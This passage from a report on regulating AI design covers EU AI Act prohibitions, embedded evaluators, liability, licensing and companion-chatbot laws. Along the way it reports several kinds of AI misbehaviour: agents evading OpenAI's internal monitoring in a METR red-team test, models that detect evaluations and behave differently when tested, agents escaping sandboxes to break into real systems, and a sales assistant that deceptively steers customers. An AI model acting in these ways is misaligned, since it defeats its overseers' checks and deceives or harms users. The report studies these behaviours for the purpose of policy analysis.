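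Kai Chen of OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that there is "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards", and that the company hopes its own framework will inform regulation. That is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI ignored a clear rule. But such a framework doesn't help if a developer never notices an incident, or its managers decide it isn't worth publishing. Employees who disagree can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company.

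Public incident databases collect cases from news reports and volunteers so that researchers can look for patterns across companies. They can include only what becomes public. In May, an entry on RubyGems would have attributed the attack to unknown people with unknown motives, and might not have mentioned AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that proposals for official reporting systems often have conflicting designs and goals. A system meant to identify whom to punish discourages companies from reporting near misses, which a system meant for learning needs in large numbers.

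### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company doesn't have to wait for a report. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

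OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Researchers with inside access have already found problems that outsiders could hardly have discovered. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, a gap it has since closed for its most capable models.

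METR's position is weaker than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. METR is on site because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank can't send its examiners home, and they report to an authority that can order changes.

Even redactions meant to be narrow can matter a great deal. In November, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's AI research had become. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could make the race between developers worse. But readers then have to take METR's word for the conclusion. If the AI Office needed the missing evidence to check compliance with the Act, it could ask Anthropic for it and keep it confidential.

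## Laws that restrict design

Some laws limit what a company may build or sell, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. A prohibition makes a product or practice illegal. A design duty allows the product but requires particular features, such as a reminder to take a break. A licensing rule requires a company to get permission before it launches a product. Regulators can also take a product off the market. If a defective design injures someone, a court can make the company pay damages, which gives other companies a reason to choose safer designs.

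### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system if four elements are all present:

- Technique: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Objective or effect: the aim or the result of these techniques is to distort people's behaviour materially.
- Impaired decision: the distortion appreciably reduces people's ability to make an informed decision, and they make one they would not otherwise have made.
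- Significant harm: the decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain how the Commission interprets these elements. In its view, manipulation can be illegal even if the person notices it, as long as they can't control or resist its effect. This is closer to Klenk's view than to the view that manipulation must be hidden. The Commission also holds that manipulation can be illegal even if nobody intends it. For example, a model might pick it up from manipulative text in its training data, or learn that it earns higher ratings from people. The Commission excludes "merely incidental" manipulation if the developer has taken appropriate preventive measures.

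One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that recognises it is being evaluated, stops its undesirable behaviour and resumes it afterwards. This may be illegal if it is likely to cause significant harm. The example could matter a great deal because recent models often suspect they are being tested, but the article is hard to apply to it because the people deceived are testers. An authority would have to show that the deception changed one of their decisions, such as whether to release the model, and that harm followed.

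### The bookshop's assistant under the ban

Suppose the bookseller tells its assistant to promote sponsored novels and hide that it is doing so. The technique is probably deceptive, and the authority can prove the objective if it can get the instructions.

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how an authority might prove that customers made a different decision. With the persuasive assistant, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the assistant listed sponsored books first but didn't promote them. The share of sponsored choices that would not have happened without the persuasion is therefore at least:

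(61.2 − 26.8) ÷ 61.2 = 56%

Nobody can tell which customers chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion, but for any one customer who chose one, the persuasion more likely than not made the difference. A fine may require stronger proof, and the authority would also have to show that customers' ability to decide was appreciably impaired. Few participants could identify the promoted books, which helps the authority's case.

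The assistant would almost certainly be legal under Article 5(1)(a), because the harm to each customer is too small. A customer who buys the wrong novel loses a few euros. If a million customers each overpaid by €2, they would lose €2 million in total, but the European Commission says that the effect on each individual must be material and significant. The number of victims matters only once that condition is met. The same sales techniques could be illegal if they led customers to put their pensions into a fraudulent investment.

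Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This prohibition also has a significant-harm requirement. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, although exploiting it could fall under Article 5(1)(a).

Ordinary consumer law poses a greater risk to the bookseller. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies if a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a buying decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it does not require significant harm. A company can break this law even with accurate information if the presentation is misleading, so a truthful warning about low stock may still be illegal.

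### A ban on an effect

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits a combination of technique, effect and harm, rather than any particular component or training method. Two bookshops could therefore use the same model with the same memory and tools, and only one of them might break the law. An authority can find the prohibited combination only by examining instructions and conversations or by running experiments. The article is written as a restriction, but enforcing it depends on detection, much like enforcing the hard denies in Anthropic's coding agent.

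The ban still affects design indirectly. The Commission expects the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards before release and to forbid the banned uses in its contracts. It also says any monitoring for misuse should not become general surveillance of the companies that use the system.

Other parts of Article 5 come closer to banning a feature. Employers and schools, for example, may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An inspector can check for such a system without reading any conversations. Rosenberg's narrower proposal would extend a similar ban to persuasion. The Commission considers it manipulation when a shop secretly reads customers' emotions to sell them things at higher prices, but this currently breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it is also likely to cause significant harm.

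A newer prohibition, which refers to design explicitly, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under the amended text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a developer may not sell a system that lacks adequate safeguards if its design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes.

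Lawmakers could write a similar rule for manipulation. It might prohibit a shopping assistant whose design reproducibly leads it to make false claims about stock. An authority could test for this by staging a few hundred conversations and comparing the assistant's claims with the stock records, without having to prove that anyone was harmed. This works less well for subtle steering, because testers would first have to agree on what counts as a violation.

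### Whether the ban is too hard to prove

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) predicted that the Commission's first version of the ban would have little practical effect. That version required an intent to distort behaviour, which few sellers would admit to. It also required physical or psychological harm to an individual, although harm can build up through events that each look minor. The paper argued that the ban added little to consumer law.

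Lawmakers addressed some of this criticism. The final text covers unintended effects, manipulative and deceptive techniques that are not subliminal, and harm to groups. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the changes as broadening the ban's scope. The guidelines count financial harm and recognise that psychological harm can accumulate. But the final text also requires the harm to be "significant", a word the draft did not contain.

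Harm may be hardest to prove when it is most severe. A bookseller's effect on customers is measurable because thousands of them make similar choices. But if a companion chatbot isolates one depressed user over a year, nobody can observe how that person would have fared without it.

Defenders of the narrow wording reply that a wider ban would catch ordinary persuasion. A ban without the harm element might cover a charity appeal that makes donors feel guilty or a coach who frightens smokers into quitting. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because violating them interferes most with other people's freedoms and carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It places persuasion outside the ban when the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose.

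Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point to a middle option in Canadian privacy law, which allows companies to use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. A test like this would remove the need to prove harm, but companies would find it harder to predict what a court would accept. Given the size of the fines, it seems reasonable to reserve the AI Act's ban for serious harm and to use consumer law against the bookseller. This approach only works if consumer authorities can get the assistant's instructions and logs.

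### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted in May that member states were still choosing their enforcement authorities. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibitions yet, citing a lack of practical cases. The Commission decided to keep watching dark patterns, addictive design and AI companions.

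One member state suggested prohibiting AI systems intended to develop or spread malicious software, but the Commission considered existing laws sufficient for now. A ban based on intended purpose would have done little about the 2026 break-ins, because the developers hadn't intended their agents to attack real systems.

National authorities enforce the prohibitions for most AI systems. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an illegal system within 15 working days. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the planned amendments would put the AI Office in charge of systems whose developer also made the underlying model. A bookseller that rents a model would then answer to a national authority, while OpenAI would answer to the AI Office for ChatGPT. The AI Office's first formal requests, in August, were not about manipulation.

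### Taking a model off the market

Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to act against general-purpose models themselves. According to Christoph, the Office can demand information, then evaluate the model, and finally require the developer to fix a problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

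The European Commission says in its published answers on enforcement that informal "technical compliance dialogues" remain its first choice. But on 11 September, after the disclosures about OpenAI's agents, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

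The procedure for using these powers was still a draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

A developer can, technically, easily withdraw a model that runs on its own computers by switching off access for European customers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could simply say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which fixes they can demand, and suggests that these might include restricting internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem. Such a restriction would be more useful than a recall after a break-in, because it would also apply to the next model.

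It is unclear whether these powers apply to models still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If an agent escapes from a sandbox, its developer can argue that it never meant to test the agent in the real world. That argument is weaker if the developer deliberately gave the agent open internet access.

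As noted earlier, the Commission says that developers' duties begin with a model's large pre-training run. Even if that is right, a company can't withdraw an unreleased model from the market, so the Commission would have to order safety measures instead. Article 93, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, allows it to order measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission therefore needs access to the unreleased model first, and a developer could dispute that too. A company that plans to sell its next model in Europe has a reason to cooperate, but one that keeps its best models for internal use has less to lose by refusing.

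### Rules for companion chatbots

Companion chatbots simulate a friend or partner. Lawmakers have been more willing to regulate their design than the design of shopping assistants, mostly to protect children.

| | California: SB 243 | China: draft rules on human-like AI | US Congress: GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Draft published in December 2025 | Bill introduced in October 2025 |
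| Reminders | Every three hours, for users known to be minors | After two hours of continuous use | Every 30 minutes |
| Children | Measures against sexually explicit content | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No AI companions for minors |
| Suicide risk | Operator must have a published protocol | A person takes over the conversation | Criminal penalties for chatbots that encourage suicide |

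The Chinese and federal columns describe the texts as first published, and later versions may differ.

SB 243 restricts design less than it seems to. The reminders it requires are a form of disclosure, and its suicide protocol works only if the chatbot or operator recognises the danger. An earlier version would have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the law. SB 243 also excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it doesn't apply to the bookshop's assistant. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

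China's draft goes further by prohibiting certain design goals. Providers may not aim to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them addicted. An inspector could look for evidence of such goals in planning documents and training rewards. But a company that rewards its model for long conversations might say that it only wants satisfied customers, so a rule against that reward would be easier to enforce.

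The GUARD Act's ban for minors is the clearest restriction of the three, since it doesn't depend on noticing that a child is in trouble. But companies have to find out which users are children, and age checks make errors and collect personal data from adults. A ban can also keep minors from useful products. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed another bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors.

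### How liability affects design

Product liability law doesn't require anyone to approve a design in advance. Its influence comes from the prospect of paying for injuries. In many US states, a court compares the product with a reasonable alternative. Roughly, the original design is defective if:

extra cost of the alternative < reduction in the chance of injury × cost of the injury

Suppose an agent that runs household appliances has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a fire that does $50,000 of harm. A version that can't switch on the oven while nobody is home reduces the chance to 1 in 100,000, which prevents $4.50 of expected harm per household each year. If the restriction costs less than that, including the lost convenience, the company should have built it in. The court is then making much the same cost comparison as the one earlier, but after a fire has happened.

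Chatbot companies now face claims of this kind. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI companion app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT's design fostered psychological dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility.

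These cases concern features such as memory, simulated affection and the lack of a hard stop. A company that expects similar lawsuits may change those features for all its users. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would declare that AI systems are products, which could remove some of the uncertainty.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires, so breaking a design rule in the AI Act could help to prove a claim. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage. If the company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the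 court can presume a defect.

### Gaps in liability for agents

The directive fits household products better than agents that attack outsiders. Only individuals can claim under it, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. Hugging Face and RubyGems would therefore have to rely on national negligence law, where they would normally need to show that the developer had been careless. The bookshop's customers couldn't claim under the directive either, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

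The directive may not cover internal research models that are still in testing, because it applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service. Gianmarco Gori, the legal scholar quoted earlier, pointed out to Soares that a manufacturer can also argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. If an agent escapes, a court could accept that argument simply because the developer didn't want the escape, or it could examine what the developer did to prevent one. Examining the precautions makes more sense, because otherwise a developer with a poorly sealed sandbox could use the escape as its defence.

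It can also be unclear which company is responsible when an agent causes harm. The deployer can blame the model's training, and the developer can blame the deployer's instructions or tools. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) considers the remaining gaps especially important for model developers. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

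### Licences

Under the laws described so far, a company can usually launch first, and the authorities then have to find any problems. A licensing system would require the company to get permission before launch. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one for advanced general-purpose models in 2023, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to Congress the same year. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission about models that reach its threshold for systemic risk, but doesn't require permission to release them.

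Licensing suits harms that nobody could reverse after a launch. Cohen and colleagues give the same reason for banning some long-term planners altogether. But the licensing body would have to judge safety from tests that a capable model might recognise. It would also need many more experts. If each of about 30 developers released four models a year, the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described would have less than four person-months for each model. Christoph cites Pour Demain's recommendation to expand the relevant staff to at least 160 by 2030, which would allow about 16 person-months. A slow process would also protect established companies from competition, because they can withstand delays better than new ones.

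A licence for release would not have stopped the break-ins during internal testing. To stop them, a licence would have to cover training or testing, and inspectors would need to check sandboxes before the agents ran.

### Open models and foreign services

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are difficult to restrict after release because nobody can recall saved copies, and users can remove safeguards or write new instructions. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover the practices prohibited by Article 5, so developers can't avoid those prohibitions by giving a system away. However, the Act's duties for deployers don't apply to individuals using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission does not consider criminal activity purely personal, but this is unlikely to deter someone who already intends to commit fraud.

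The Act applies to foreign services if their output is used in the EU, but it is harder to fine a company with no office or assets there. Authorities can put pressure on app stores or payment firms, but determined users can still get around them.

Despite these limits, restrictions on legitimate products can reduce everyday manipulation even if criminals ignore them. Most shoppers use services from companies such as large booksellers, which have reason to comply because they could lose their reputation and assets. The restrictions do much less against deliberate attacks, where potential victims need secure systems whatever the law says.

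### Free speech

In the United States, companies argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Users may also have a right to receive it. Laws that single out speech for its content face the strictest review, so a general ban on manipulative conversation would be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The ban would also have to define manipulation clearly enough that companies didn't suppress lawful arguments to be safe.

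Supporters reply that many design limits don't depend on what a chatbot says. A required break after two hours applies whether the conversation is about poetry or politics. A rule against rewarding a model for long conversations limits how the company trains it without forbidding any idea. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, which helps justify a ban on false claims about stock but not on an honest, one-sided sales pitch.

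Design is harder to distinguish from speech when the feature is the way a chatbot talks. A rule against simulated affection concerns design, but it also limits what the chatbot may say. In *Garcia*, the judge declined to hold at an early stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech, and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. A company could still compare its training choices to social media platforms' editorial decisions about what to show, which the Supreme Court said in 2024 can be protected. That comparison is more convincing for a company that trains its model to express a particular outlook than for one that trains it to keep teenagers talking.
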